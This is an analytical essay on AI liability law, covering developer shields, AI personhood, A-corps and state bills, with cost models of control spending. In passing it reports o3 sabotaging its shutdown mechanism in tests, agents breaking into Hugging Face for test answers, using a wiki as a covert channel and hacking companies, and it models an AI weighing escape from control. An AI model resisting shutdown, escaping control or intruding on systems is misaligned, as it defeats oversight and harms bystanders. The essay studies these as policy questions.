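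The bill is less strict with developers than with owners and users. The owner or user who directed the system would be responsible for any harm, while a developer could be liable if a defect caused it. An owner is anyone who "creates, controls, deploys, operates" or otherwise has authority over a system, so a developer may also be an owner. A court would then have to decide which provision applies.

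Ohio has not passed it. The Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 469* page lists three hearings in October and November 2025. The industry group TechNet testified against the bill at the last one. Nick Evans of the Ohio Capital Journal reported that Claggett promised amendments, including a tighter definition of AI. Claggett chairs the committee that has the bill, so the delay is not due to a lack of access. A year later, Ford (2026) reported in *Ohio AI regulations likely to stall as lawmakers approach December deadline* that eight AI bills were waiting in that committee and that the state was unlikely to pass major AI regulation before its December deadline.

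The Nonhuman Rights Project, an animal-rights group, challenged Utah's ban as a violation of the separation of powers, and the case was pending in June 2026. Rost objects that the existing bans are permanent. He would let them expire after ten years unless legislators renewed them, or require a review if a scientific body found that the evidence on AI consciousness had materially changed.

No court has granted an AI system personhood, so the bans leave developers' incentives roughly unchanged. They rule out one possible shield in advance, but a legislature could still cap a developer's liability or set up a compensation fund, and an AI system may still be able to run a company that is itself a legal person. Hoel and Aguirre (2026) report in *The Rights Monster* that Delaware is exploring a company run entirely by an AI agent. They want a human to control every AI system and courts to be able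 to read the record of its decisions. Free speech law could also shield developers. Ehrett (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Theories of Personhood*, describes how the chatbot company Character.AI, sued by the parents of a teenager who had killed himself, argued that the First Amendment protects speech whatever its source. A company that won on this argument would have a liability shield for what its chatbots say, even in a state that had banned AI personhood.

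### How much a developer spends on control

The economist Steven Shavell set out the logic behind these worries in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). A person who cannot pay in full for an accident can lose only his assets, however great the harm. He therefore takes too little care, and does more of the dangerous activity than he would if he had to pay for all its consequences. He also has less reason to buy liability insurance, because part of the premium would cover damages he could never have paid. A legal cap on liability gives a rich developer the same incentives as a poor one, because it limits how much the developer can lose, just as a lack of assets does.

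Let c be the amount a developer spends on control, p(c) the probability that its system causes serious harm, and L the amount the developer pays if that happens. If it cares only about its own expected costs, it chooses c to minimise

c + p(c)L.

Consider an invented system that could do harm of 1,000, with all amounts in millions of dollars. If the developer spends nothing on control, the probability of harm is 10%. Every additional 13.9 it spends cuts that probability in half, so that

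p(c) = 0.10 · exp(−c/20).

At any level of spending, one more million reduces the developer's expected payment by about p(c)L/20. The million is worth spending as long as this saving is greater than one. The developer therefore stops when p(c)L has fallen to 20, which gives

c = 20 · ln(L/200)

when L is more than 200. If L is 200 or less, even the first million costs more than it saves, and the developer spends nothing.

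| Rule | What the developer pays if harm occurs | Spending on control | Probability of harm | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full liability | 1,000 | 32.2 | 2% | 20 |
| Liability capped at 300 | 300 | 8.1 | 6.7% | 67 |
| Liability capped at 200 or less | 200 or less | 0 | 10% | 100 |
| Fund with a flat fee | Nothing beyond the fee | 0 | 10% | 100 |
| Insurance with a premium that tracks p(c) | Nothing beyond the premium | 32.2 | 2% | 20 |

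Under full liability the developer bears the whole cost of accidents, so the 32.2 it spends on control is also the best amount for society as a whole. With a cap of 300, it spends 24 less on control, and expected harm rises by 47. Lowering the cap from 200 to 100 or to zero doesn't affect safety, because the developer already spends nothing on control at 200, but victims would collect less.

The arrangements in the last two rows both compensate victims in full. Unlike the flat fee, a premium equal to expected claims falls by the same amount as the expected harm, which restores the full 32.2. If the fund had to cover its costs from this one firm, the premium would also be cheaper for the developer, because the flat fee would have to be 100, while control and the premium together cost 52. In a large pool this advantage disappears, because under a flat fee each developer gains from the care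 the others take and pays for little of the harm it adds. The premium also works only if the insurer can tell how well the developer controls its systems.

These figures assume strict liability. Shavell showed that negligence can preserve care at a lower level of assets, because a defendant who meets the standard owes nothing. If courts require spending of 32.2 and damages are capped at 400, a developer that complies pays 32.2. One that falls short does best by spending 13.9 and then faces expected damages of 20, for a total of 33.9, so complying is slightly cheaper. Under strict liability with the same cap, the developer would spend only 13.9. But once the cap drops below about 370, falling short is cheaper under negligence too. The advantage of negligence also depends on courts knowing what adequate control of an AI system looks like, and they have had little practice judging it.

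### A shield only for developers that give up control

A serious accident usually costs the developer money whatever the liability rule, because the developer may lose customers, have to withdraw the system, or damage its own equipment. Suppose these losses come to 400. Without a shield, the developer stands to lose 1,400 and spends 38.9 on control, which reduces the probability of harm to 1.4%. With a complete shield, it stands to lose only the 400, so it spends 13.9 and the probability is 5%. The shield more than triples the risk, but the developer still has a reason to spend something on control.

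The law could offer the same complete shield only to developers that give up control, for example by relieving them of liability once a system is autonomous enough to become a legal person. Parliament's 2017 idea could have become such a rule if legislators had also released manufacturers from liability.

If the developer gives up control, it spends nothing on control and the probability of harm stays at 10%, so its expected cost is 10% of 400, or 40. If it keeps control, it pays 38.9 for control and faces expected losses of 20, for a total of 58.9. It therefore gives up control and saves about 19. Expected harm to other people rises from 14 to 100, and the combined cost to the developer and its victims rises from 58.9 to 140.

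A general shield lowers a developer's spending on control, but the developer can still keep a monitoring system that pays for itself by protecting the developer's own business. If the shield is conditional on the AI system's autonomy, a developer that keeps the monitoring system would lose the shield, so it may switch off even a control that is free to run. It would prefer to keep control only if its own losses exceeded about 620.

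The penalty is easy to remove in this example. If a developer that gave up control still had to pay at least 190 of the 1,000, keeping control would be cheaper. The Future of Life Institute's bill would go much further by treating a lack of workable controls as evidence of a defect. If the developer remained fully liable after giving up control, its expected cost would be 140, and it would have no reason to give up control.

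Rules that aren't liability shields can have some of the same effect. Under Ohio's House Bill 469, a victim can hold a parent company liable if the parent directly controlled development, deployment or risk decisions while trying to shield itself through layers of companies. The provision is aimed at evasion, but it also gives a parent company some reason to leave safety decisions to its subsidiary. The bill partly offsets this by also exposing to liability anyone who deliberately underfunds an AI subsidiary to avoid paying damages.

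### Assumptions behind the numbers

In the model, a court always traces the harm to the developer. If only half of valid claims succeed, the developer expects to pay 500 for an accident that does 1,000 of harm. If its own losses are left out, it spends 18.3 on control, and the probability of harm is 4% even without a shield. If only one claim in five succeeds, it spends nothing on control, so a shield cannot reduce its spending further. The Future of Life Institute's bill is meant to make valid claims more likely to succeed. Developers would have to keep logs, test results and incident reports for six years, and a court could draw conclusions against a developer that failed to produce them.

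The developer must also be able to foresee the risk. Suppose it thinks the initial probability of harm is 1% when it is 10%. It will spend nothing on control, even if it faces the full 1,400, because by its estimate no precaution is worth the money. Liability will help only if the prospect of a lawsuit, or an insurer's questions, leads it to investigate. Engineers who have never seen an agent break out of a test network may well underestimate the probability of harm by that much, and the first few accidents would probably correct their estimate more than a change in the law would.

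Finally, the argument assumes that more spending produces more control. Some money goes to compliance documents that make nobody safer, and researchers may not yet know how to control the most capable systems at any price. If control were five times as expensive, so that halving the risk cost 69 instead of 13.9, full liability of 1,000 would lead the developer to spend nothing on it. The developer might still run the system less often or not release it. The model leaves out these responses, but a shield would weaken the incentive for them too, as in Shavell's point about dangerous activities.

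The harm done by a conditional shield depends less on these assumptions. Suppose again that the developer's own losses are 400. A developer that puts the initial risk at 1% expects to lose 14 if it keeps control and remains liable, but only 4 if it gives up control and gets the shield. A developer that faces the fivefold cost of control also does better by giving it up. Weak enough courts would remove this incentive, because a developer that rarely loses lawsuits gains little from a shield. In the original example, though, the developer would keep control only if fewer than about one in seven claims succeeded.

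## The case for making AI systems answer for themselves

In the previous section's cost model, only the developer could prevent an accident. But an AI agent that plans its own steps could also prevent many accidents by choosing different ones. Some scholars therefore want the law to threaten the system as well as the people behind it, and they see legal personhood as a way to do that. If the threat worked, personhood would add a deterrent that ordinary liability lacks.

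### An agent with something to lose

In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), two law professors and a philosopher, compare AI agents to a Walmart employee who goes on a murderous rampage. Holding Walmart liable gives it a reason to screen and supervise its staff, but it cannot read every employee's intentions or watch everyone all day. The employee knows what he is planning and can prevent the killings simply by not committing them. A law that could punish only Walmart would give no incentive to the person best placed to prevent them. They argue that a law that can reach only developers and users has the same flaw, because people delegate work to AI agents so that they don't have to check each decision. Some of the people behind an agent will also be abroad, dead or judgment-proof.

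A court could deter an AI agent from causing harm by threatening to confiscate its money or computing power. An agent needs computing power to run at all, and it needs money whether it is running a vending machine or looking for new drugs, so the threat of losing either can make causing harm a worse way to reach its goal. The agent doesn't have to be conscious or afraid for this to work, as long as it pursues some result and changes course when the consequences change. AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) makes a similar argument, but points out that fines deter companies through the humans inside them, who fear prison, lawsuits or angry shareholders. An AI-run company would have to respond to fines without those humans.

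Salib and Goldstein argued in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024) that legal rights for AI systems could protect people. Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025), in *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?*, draw on that paper for the idea that a stable legal status could make cooperation the better strategy for an advanced system. Suppose a system could try to escape its developer's control, with a one in ten chance of gaining resources worth 1,000 to its goals and otherwise gaining nothing. The attempt is worth 100 on average. If the system can't own anything, it gains nothing from lawful work, so it does better to try to escape. If it can keep 150 from lawful work, and would forfeit that by trying to escape, it does better to stay. But if a more capable system had a two in ten chance, the attempt would be worth 200, and the law would have to let it keep more than that from lawful work to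 make staying the better choice.

### Which AI did it?

Arbel and his co-authors think the law cannot deter AI agents until it can tell them apart. They imagine someone in 2030 who lets a Claude agent improve a slow home internet connection. The agent starts seventeen copies of itself, consults another company's model, and brings in cheap open-source agents and an outside mapping service. Three months later the FBI arrives because the home network has been connecting through a defence contractor's. The open-source agents no longer exist, and nobody claims the agent that approved the connection.

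One difficulty, called thin identity, is finding the human behind an act. Banks face a similar problem when they verify who their customers are. AI agents make it harder because a user who fears being sued would rather have an agent that nobody can trace, and starting another copy of an agent is far easier than stealing a person's identity.

The harder problem is thick identity, which means finding the lasting AI agent whose goals led to the act. The article illustrates it with identical twins, Anna and Betty. Whenever Betty misbehaves, Anna gets the blame. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, she has no reason to stop. If both are happy as long as either gets what she wants, punishing one is useless, and Anna may even confess to protect Betty. The law would have to treat the twins as two agents in the first case and as one in the second. For AI, it would have to decide whether seventeen copies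 with different tasks are one agent or seventeen, and whether an agent is still the same agent after it gets a new model or a new memory. Researchers cannot yet determine the answer from a model's weights.

The authors' solution is a new kind of company, the algorithmic corporation or "A-corp", which humans own and AI systems run. It would work as follows:

1. A human registers the company and is publicly listed as its owner. The company can hold property, make contracts, sue and be sued.
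2. The owner gives an AI manager a cryptographic key. In law, whatever the manager does with the key is the company's act.
3. The manager issues narrower permissions to other AI systems. One copy may inspect the network settings but not change them, while another may spend up to $100. Banks and suppliers check these permissions against a public registry.
4. If the company harms someone, the victim sues it and collects from its property. The signed record of its actions leads back to the permission used and to the owner.

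The register and the signed record deal with thin identity. Under the proposal, thick identity should emerge from the manager's own interest in protecting the company's money. If a manager gives wide permissions to an AI with different goals, that AI can spend the money on those goals or incur damages that the company must pay. For example, a manager told to book a flight to Istanbul might let a copy told to book one to Copenhagen compare taxi prices, but not buy tickets until it had proved reliable. Companies whose managers misjudge this will run out of money and computing power and close. In the companies that survive, the AI systems with the most authority should share goals, so that the company responds to the threat of damages as a single agent.

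However, this kind of competition selects for solvent companies, which may not be lawful. An A-corp that defrauds its customers without getting caught survives too, and probably grows faster. The companies that fail may also leave victims behind.

### What the owner and the developer would still owe

An A-corp's owner would normally lose no more than their stake in the company. A court could hold the owner liable for more if they had underfunded the company, mixed its funds with personal ones or used it to hide a fraud. An owner who ordered a wrongful act would be liable for it. Anyone who negligently or intentionally created a harmful AI system would also be liable, even if the system acted through an A-corp. The proposal therefore shields the owner, who will often be the deployer or user, but leaves the developer liable for carelessness. A developer that also owned the A-corp would have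 limited liability as its owner, but not for its own carelessness in making the system. Arbel and colleagues would accept more liability for owners, even unlimited liability, if experience showed it was needed.

Part of the proposal's case for the cap is that liability deters nobody when the human could not practicably have prevented the harm. That may be true on the day of the accident, but how much an owner can practicably prevent depends on what developers spent on monitoring in the years before. The prospect of paying for accidents gives developers a reason to spend that money. Strict liability would preserve this incentive, but the proposal does not require it.

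Under the cap, an owner who gives the system orders also risks personal liability for them, while an owner who hands over control and stops monitoring it risks only the stake, unless a court finds that inattention negligent. A Roman master whose slave managed a *peculium* had much the same choice.

### AI-run companies under existing law

A developer may not need a new statute for its software to act much like a legal person. The law professor Shawn Bayern has argued for years that the limited liability company (LLC), an American business form, already makes this possible. An LLC's founders can write most of its internal rules themselves in an operating agreement. *The Implications of Modern Business-Entity Law for the Regulation of Autonomous Systems* (Bayern, 2016) explains that such an agreement can give legal effect to whatever an algorithm decides.

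Bayern (2019), in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, describes how a founder could leave a program in control of an LLC. The founder creates the company, adopts an operating agreement under which the program makes the decisions, transfers the program and its hardware to the company, and resigns, leaving it with no members. Another lawyer, Matthew Scherer, objects that courts would not let an LLC continue without members. Bayern thinks they would, but offers a workaround in which the founder creates two LLCs, makes each a member of the other, and leaves both. Delaware's corporate law stops a company from voting its own shares through a subsidiary, but the typical LLC statute has no such rule.

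In a blog post, Bayern (2019) asks whether a company with no members differs from one with thousands of members who can act only unanimously. He also expects that if one state permits memberless companies, they can probably operate in others. They would still be subject to lawsuits and regulation, and the program running the company would need to be able to hire a lawyer or risk losing by default.

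In *Algorithmic Entities*, LoPucki (2018) doubts that an LLC can lack members, but he accepts that the paired version works and finds it alarming. He expects AI-run companies to do best in crime, because they would be "harder to catch and impossible to punish". They could copy themselves, move to another jurisdiction and hide who or what controls them. He doubts that governments will stop this, since many compete to sell company registrations. Delaware earned more than a quarter of its revenue that way in 2005.

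LoPucki and the A-corp's designers are partly describing different kinds of company. LoPucki's has no human owner, and he considers a program to control a company only if no human takes part in the company's decisions and the program's maker can no longer modify it. An A-corp has a named owner and a public record. Arbel and his co-authors would stop companies from moving to lax jurisdictions by making registration a condition of access to American markets and computing power. Their registry is still only a proposal, though, and anonymous LLCs already exist. Arbel and his co-authors note that federal rules on reporting a company's real owners exempt companies created in the United States.

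LoPucki's version would tempt a developer to give up control deliberately. He points out that the founder of such a company can program it beforehand to pay them its surplus. The founder could then profit from a system that nobody can correct. Resigning from the LLC would not excuse a founder who had built the system carelessly, but the victim would first have to identify the founder.

The AI Frontiers essay suggests that the same gap could allow an experiment. State laws against AI personhood don't settle whether AI systems may run a company, so an AI-run company could provide evidence on whether legal incentives change an AI system's behaviour. The essay opposes blanket bans because they would be hard to undo and could rule out useful forms of liability. It favours narrow trials, but acknowledges that today's language models probably shouldn't have personhood and that a badly written law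 could shield developers. A trial would not need a liability shield, because the human owner could remain fully liable and keep a way to shut the company down.

### A company or a person

So far "personhood" has meant the kind a company has, which Alexander and colleagues call fictional personhood. They contrast it with legal identity, the status the law recognises in human beings. A legislature can create a company, change its rights or let a court dissolve it, but it cannot take away a human being's most basic rights. They think today's AI systems should remain objects in law. For some future systems with human-like abilities, they tentatively prefer legal identity, mainly because it would keep the law coherent once people want to marry robots or leave them an inheritance.

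By their analysis, fictional personhood has a weakness as a deterrent. When somebody forms a company around an AI system, the company is the legal person and the system remains property. The system has no right of its own to the company's money, so it has less reason to rely on a bargain in which good behaviour earns lasting rewards. Giving the system inalienable rights would make the bargain more credible.

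Rights for AI systems would also interfere with control. A developer that discovers a dangerous flaw may need to withdraw a model permanently, which a right to life could forbid. Alexander and her co-authors reply that being a person has never meant freedom to do as one likes, and that people can take an AI system offline for a while without permanently harming it. That would let developers suspend a model, but it leaves in doubt whether they could withdraw one permanently. Alexander and her co-authors see less conflict over liability, because the maker could remain liable for an AI system that was a person, much as parents can be for their children.

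### Would the threat of losing assets work?

Chesterman (2026), in *From Slaves to Synths?*, calls making an AI system pay damages "an empty formality" if the system owns nothing. An A-corp would own something, but its designers do not specify how much. They expect trading partners to avoid companies that could not cover their debts, but a pedestrian cannot choose which company might injure them. Shavell's judgment-proof problem applies to an AI manager as much as to a human one.

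The owner can also reduce what the AI has to lose. Arbel and his co-authors acknowledge that an owner whose aims differ from the AI's might take all the assets as dividends and close the company. They suggest that owners of successful companies might instead pay the AI a kind of salary, which it could spend on its own goals. The AI would then have more to lose, but it would also have money to pursue goals that nobody fully knows.

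Threatening an AI system's assets suits an agent that runs a business for years much better than one that finishes its task in an afternoon, as many do, because a court may take years to order damages. The models that broke into Hugging Face were after the answers to a test. The prospect of losing money a year later would probably not have stopped them, because it would not have lowered their score.

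An agent could also commit its worst acts without using the company's key. A-corps identify themselves when they sign a contract or pay a bill, but an agent can break into a server without identifying itself. The proposal would make registration compulsory for AI agents that take economically significant actions, require businesses to check the agents' credentials, and punish businesses that don't. These rules would make it harder for an unregistered agent to buy computing power or sell what it stole, but they would not reveal to the server's owner which A-corp, if any, had sent the intruder.

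These authors rely on thin experimental evidence. Arbel and his co-authors built an interactive simulation in which language models change their behaviour as the legal penalties change, and they invite sceptics to try it. The simulation shows that a model can take a penalty into account when the scenario presents one, but it doesn't show whether an agent in the middle of a long task would give weight to a distant penalty that it might escape by hiding.

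In 2025 tests by Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged its shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. Telling models that they were the only copy and would never run again after being shut down changed the behaviour of those that already resisted, but it made them resist more. A law that punishes an AI system by cutting off its computing power might likewise make the system harder to control.

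The A-corp's designers argue that people could switch off any one AI system without provoking resistance if the systems inside a company came to treat the company's survival as their own. They admit that some systems may still resist for their own reasons. Palisade also found that o3 resisted less when the prompt asked it to allow "the machine", rather than "yourself", to be shut down, while other models showed no such effect. An agent that weighs costs and benefits consistently should not be so sensitive to wording, which is a reason to doubt how reliably these models would respond to legal penalties.

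Rewards may be easier to test than penalties. Alexander and her co-authors describe a pilot in which Ryan Greenblatt and Kyle Fish offered Claude financial incentives and donated money to a charity it chose. They suggest that developers would have a more stable way to reward good behaviour if Claude could hold assets in its own name.

### Copies

Copying would be costly for an A-corp because a new copy gets no money unless the manager shares some. A copy that escaped onto the internet would have no company and would struggle to find anywhere to run if sellers of computing power required registration. The authors also expect the costs of registering and funding each company to stop managers from creating a new one for every task. This depends on how high those costs are. If a new company costs $500 and a judgment would cost $5 million, a manager can cheaply avoid the judgment by abandoning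 the old company.

Copies of one model that work for different owners are a more serious problem. A million people might each own an A-corp run by the same model. If each copy pursues only its own company's interests, fining a company deters the copy that runs it. But if the copies share a goal, like the twins who are happy when either succeeds, losing one company in a million hardly matters to them. By the authors' own reasoning, the law would then have to punish all the companies together, including those whose owners and customers had nothing to do with the harm. The authors predict that competition will favour copies that put their own company first, but they do not test this.

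The developer can retrain the model and replace all the copies on its own servers at once. If the same flaw appears at a thousand companies, only the developer can fix it everywhere, and liability gives it a reason to do so.

### Adding to the developer's incentive or replacing it

A legislature could make the AI system liable and leave the developer fully liable too, or it could make the system liable in the developer's place. The results differ in the cost model, where an accident again does 1,000 of harm and has a 10% probability if the developer spends nothing on control. Assume that a system with assets to lose takes enough care to halve the risk, whatever the developer spends.

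| Who is liable | Does the system respond? | Developer's spending on control | Probability of harm | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer only | No | 32.2 | 2% | 20 |
| Developer and system | Yes | 18.3 | 2% | 20 |
| Developer and system | No, but the developer expects it to | 18.3 | 4% | 40 |
| System only | Yes | 0 | 5% | 50 |
| System only | No | 0 | 10% | 100 |

In this model, accidents are no rarer when the developer and the AI system are both liable than when only the developer is. The developer does best financially by spending on controllability only until the risk falls to 2%, with or without the system's help, so the system's care saves the developer 13.9 and leaves victims no safer. The developer's cutback exactly offsets the system's care because of the curve used in the example, and with other curves some of the benefit would go to victims. But even a fully liable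 developer has a reason to spend less on controllability if it believes the system will take precautions itself, and if that belief is wrong, the expected harm doubles.

When the system alone is liable, the developer spends nothing and the risk is at least 5%. The threat to the system would have to cut the risk by four fifths to match what ordinary liability achieves. Chesterman warns that engineers and developers could program autonomy into their systems and then disclaim control. He would rather make code traceable, impose strict duties of oversight and require financial security for possible harm. He accepts, though, that companies built around AI systems could be acceptable if any limit on liability were transparent.

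The model probably makes the system-only rule look better than it is, because it assumes that the system responds equally well to penalties however little the developer spends. A court can punish an AI system only if somebody notices what it did and can prove it, usually from logs and monitoring that the developer pays for. A developer with no liability has less incentive to provide them, and without them the system has less reason to expect a penalty.

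Legal personhood is most useful when no developer can be sued, for example because the developer has gone bankrupt or because an unknown user abroad is running a model with public weights. A claim against the system's own assets would then give the victim something and might deter the system a little, without weakening anyone else's incentive to keep it controllable. The law would have to keep developers liable whenever they could be found and could pay, since otherwise they could escape liability by launching systems that nobody owns.

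## The case for limiting developers' liability

Some people would limit a developer's liability even when victims can find the developer and it has the money to pay. They regard lawsuits as a slow and expensive way to make products safer, and think that regulators, customers and reputation already give developers most of their incentive to do so. If they are right, a liability shield would reduce safety only a little.

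### Rules before an accident or damages after it

Steven Shavell, who described the judgment-proof problem, compared lawsuits with regulation in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984). Liability has the advantage of leaving the choice of precautions to the firm, which usually knows more than a regulator about its own risks and the cost of reducing them. Liability is also cheaper to run, because courts act only after someone has been harmed, while inspectors have to visit careful firms as well as careless ones. But unlike regulation, liability gives a firm too little incentive to take care if the firm could not pay for all the harm it might do, or if victims are unlikely to sue because the harm is widely spread, slow to appear or hard to trace.

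For AI, the choice between liability and regulation depends on the kind of accident. When an agent wipes a company's database, the company notices and the developer can afford the damages. If a model helped somebody build a biological weapon, the damages could exceed everything the developer owns. Shavell's reasoning therefore supports regulating catastrophic risks, but he concluded that liability and regulation should usually be used together. A firm that owed nothing once it had complied with the rules would have no reason to do more than they required.

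In the earlier cost model, an accident causes $1 billion of harm and a fully liable developer spends $32.2 million on control. Suppose a regulator requires spending of $20 million. If compliance brings immunity, the developer spends only the required amount and expected harm is $37 million, whereas a developer that remains liable still spends $32.2 million and expected harm is $20 million. The requirement is still worth having where valid claims succeed too rarely for liability to induce any spending, because the developer would otherwise spend nothing on control. Immunity for compliance does not increase expected harm in this model if the regulator requires at least $32.2 million, which means the regulator has to know roughly what the developer knows.

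Kevin Frazier, a law fellow at the University of Texas, thinks it is too early to rely on tort law for AI because the field's norms are still forming. He also fears that differing state liability rules would stifle innovation and disadvantage smaller developers. The law professor Gabriel Weil disputes this in *The Case for AI Liability* (2025), a reply to Frazier's argument for a federal moratorium on state rules. Unsettled norms do make negligence hard to judge, but they also make it hard to write good regulations. Ryan Calo told Axios that negligence law can still push companies towards stronger testing and controls, much as it has in computer security.

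### When lawsuits cost more than they save

Shavell took the argument further with the economist Mitchell Polinsky in *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* (2010). They argued that for many widely sold products, product liability is probably not worth its cost. A manufacturer whose products injure people loses sales, and often has to meet safety regulations anyway, so the threat of lawsuits may do little more to improve safety. Victims often have insurance that covers some of their losses. Polinsky and Shavell also estimated that legal and administrative costs come to about a dollar for every dollar that reaches a victim.

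The table uses the cost model to show how much depends on reputation. It compares a developer that owes victims nothing with a fully liable one, for three sizes of the developer's own loss, which comes mainly from customers leaving. Total cost is the developer's spending on control plus the expected harm to the developer and its victims. Legal expenses equal expected damages, and the model ignores the effect of these expenses on the developer's behaviour.

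| Developer's own losses in an accident | Total cost without liability | Total cost with full liability | Legal expenses | Net gain from liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 52 | 20 | 28 |
| 400 | 84 | 59 | 14 | 11 |
| 1,000 | 72 | 66 | 10 | −4 |

In this example, lawsuits stop being worth their cost once the developer's own losses exceed about 650, roughly two thirds of the harm to victims. Customers can impose losses that large when they are the ones harmed and they know why. A bank whose AI agent loses its records will cancel the contract and warn other banks. Strangers harmed by an agent have no contract to cancel, and the agent's customer may even like what it did. The Australian whose agent got him a place in a full fitness class may have been pleased until he learned how it had done so.

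The law professors John Goldberg and Benjamin Zipursky replied in *The Easy Case for Products Liability Law* (2010) that the evidence was too thin to support such doubts about deterrence. They also objected that comparing costs and benefits leaves out one purpose of product liability, which is to give an injured person a way to hold the manufacturer to account. Polinsky and Shavell stood by their view in a rejoinder the same year. Neither side's argument settles how well customers can judge a product's safety without lawsuits, which are one way they learn about it. In its complaint against OpenAI, for instance, California alleges more than 80 losses of control.

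### What happened when aircraft makers stopped paying

The US General Aviation Revitalization Act of 1994 offers a rare chance to see what people do when a manufacturer's liability ends. Under the Act, the maker of a small aircraft generally stops being liable for accidents 18 years after delivering it, though a replacement part starts its own 18-year period. Makers had complained for years about lawsuits over old planes. Cessna stopped building small piston-engined aircraft in 1986, blaming the cost of liability, and resumed after the Act passed.

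The economists Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok studied the Act in *Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (2012). The Act ended a maker's liability for a plane when the plane turned eighteen. Because that age had no such legal effect before the Act, they could separate the effect of liability from the effect of age. They found that a plane became less likely to have an accident once its maker was exempt. They also looked directly at how pilots and owners behaved, and found signs of greater care. The likely explanation is moral hazard among potential victims, who had been relying partly on the prospect of damages from the maker and now had more to lose in a crash.

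This is good evidence that a liability shield can make users more careful, and it complicates the claim that shields always reduce safety. It is much weaker evidence about manufacturers. The exemption starts at least 18 years after the maker designed the plane, when the maker can do little about it beyond issuing warnings and repair instructions. A maker designing a new plane still faces 18 years of possible lawsuits. Federal aviation regulators also continued to set rules for maintenance and pilots. A law that protected makers from lawsuits starting with a plane's first flight would be a better comparison for an AI developer's shield, but Congress did not pass one.

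The Act also leaves a maker liable if it hid relevant safety information from the regulator, or if the person harmed was not aboard. If an old plane crashes into a house, the pilot's family usually cannot sue the maker, but the people in the house can. Passengers also lose their claims, unless they are patients travelling for emergency treatment, so Congress did not divide people strictly by how much control they had. But it did keep the maker liable to people on the ground, who could do nothing about the plane's maintenance.

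### Could strangers protect themselves from an AI agent?

Most organisations that AI agents have broken into were bystanders. LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* lists several incidents besides the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's agents took over a German wiki to use as a covert message board and broke into a nonpublic Australian government portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Google revealed that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during testing in May. None of these victims could have checked the agent's permissions, refused to let it run or chosen a safer model.

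Organisations that an escaped AI agent breaks into could have improved their own security. Prompt software updates, for example, protect against AI intruders as they do against human ones. But organisations already have strong reasons to take these precautions, because human hackers seldom pay damages. Shielding AI developers from liability would therefore make potential victims only slightly more careful, while removing part of the developers' reason to keep their agents from escaping.

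The deployer is more like the aircraft owner. It decides what an agent may access, which actions need a person's approval and when to switch the agent off. If deployers could no longer recover their losses from developers, some would probably restrict their agents more. This is an argument for limiting deployers' claims against developers while leaving strangers' claims intact.

The Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, introduced in June 2025, comes fairly close to this idea. The bill would shield a developer from civil liability for its product's errors when a professional such as a doctor or lawyer uses the product to serve a client. The developer would have to publish the specification that governs the system's behaviour and a model card describing its performance and limits. It would also have to keep these documents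 up to date and tell professionals about known failures. According to NBC News, the bill would not cover self-driving vehicles, recklessness or wilful misconduct. Lummis's office complained of "unbounded legal risk even when trained professionals are using these tools".

A radiologist who gets a doubtful reading from an AI system can look at the scan again, and she remains liable for malpractice if she doesn't. The RISE Act's disclosures would help her decide when to look, so in that respect the Act gives responsibility to someone who can act on it. But the patient, a third party, loses a claim against the developer, and the radiologist can correct her own readings but not the model. AI products also differ from old planes because developers keep changing them after sale. If the aviation law's rule on replacement parts applied to AI, every update would restart the developer's liability.

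### The Illinois bill

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), Senate Bill 3444, would have shielded developers from liability for catastrophes. Senator Bill Cunningham introduced it in February. It applied to models that took more than 10^26 computational operations to train or whose computing cost exceeded $100 million.

The shield covered "critical harm", meaning the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or at least $1 billion of property damage. The model had to have caused or materially enabled the harm, either through the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or by acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a human did it. A developer that had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly would owe nothing if it had published a safety protocol, followed it before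 releasing the model, and published a report on its safety assessments at release.

Oddly, under these thresholds a developer whose agent negligently did $900 million of damage would have been liable for all of it, while one whose agent did $1.1 billion might have owed nothing. In principle, a developer watching the damage approach $1 billion would have gained from letting it continue, although doing so knowingly would probably have counted as reckless and forfeited the shield.

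The requirement of "no meaningful human intervention" matters more for controllability. Suppose two AI agents each cause a blackout that does $2 billion of damage, through conduct that would be a crime if a human did it. One developer's system let an engineer reject each command, and the engineer wrongly approved the one that caused the blackout. The other developer's system acted alone. The shield may not cover the first developer, because a person meaningfully intervened, but it covers the second. This resembles the conditional shield in the cost model, which gave a developer a reason to abandon control. The incentive would be weaker in Illinois, because the shield there concerned only very large harms and a developer that removed an obviously necessary safeguard might be reckless. Under the weapons branch, human involvement made no difference.

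Developers had to do little in return for immunity. They would write their own protocols, which needed only a high-level summary of each topic. A protocol had to describe how the developer would monitor a deployed model, but immunity required the developer to follow the protocol only before release. A developer that later neglected its monitoring could keep the shield unless a court found it reckless. A developer with a similar protocol could instead qualify by agreeing to follow certain EU safety requirements or by giving a federal agency access to its models for testing. The federal route at least brought in outside evaluators, but the bill did not make immunity depend on what they found.

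OpenAI supported the bill. Munis (2026) reported in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* that the company said the approach would reduce the risk of serious harm while still letting people and businesses have the technology. OpenAI also hoped that state laws would inform a national framework. According to a Wired article quoted by Miller (2026) in *It's just a bill*, OpenAI had until then mostly opposed bills that could make AI companies liable, so its support for a shield seemed to mark a change of strategy.

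Its competitor Anthropic called the bill a "get-out-of-jail-free card" and backed Senate Bill 3261, which would require public safety plans and an incident reporting system, and would make developers liable when their models seriously harmed children. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Munis that liability for highly dangerous activities often does not depend on fault, and that intent would be very hard to prove where AI was involved. Weil called it "pretty indefensible" to give developers nearly complete protection in exchange for meeting a weak requirement. Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, an advocacy group, cited the group's own poll, in which 90% of people in Illinois opposed exempting AI companies from liability. The question as he described it did not mention the bill's conditions, so the poll measures attitudes to exemptions in general more than attitudes to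 this one.

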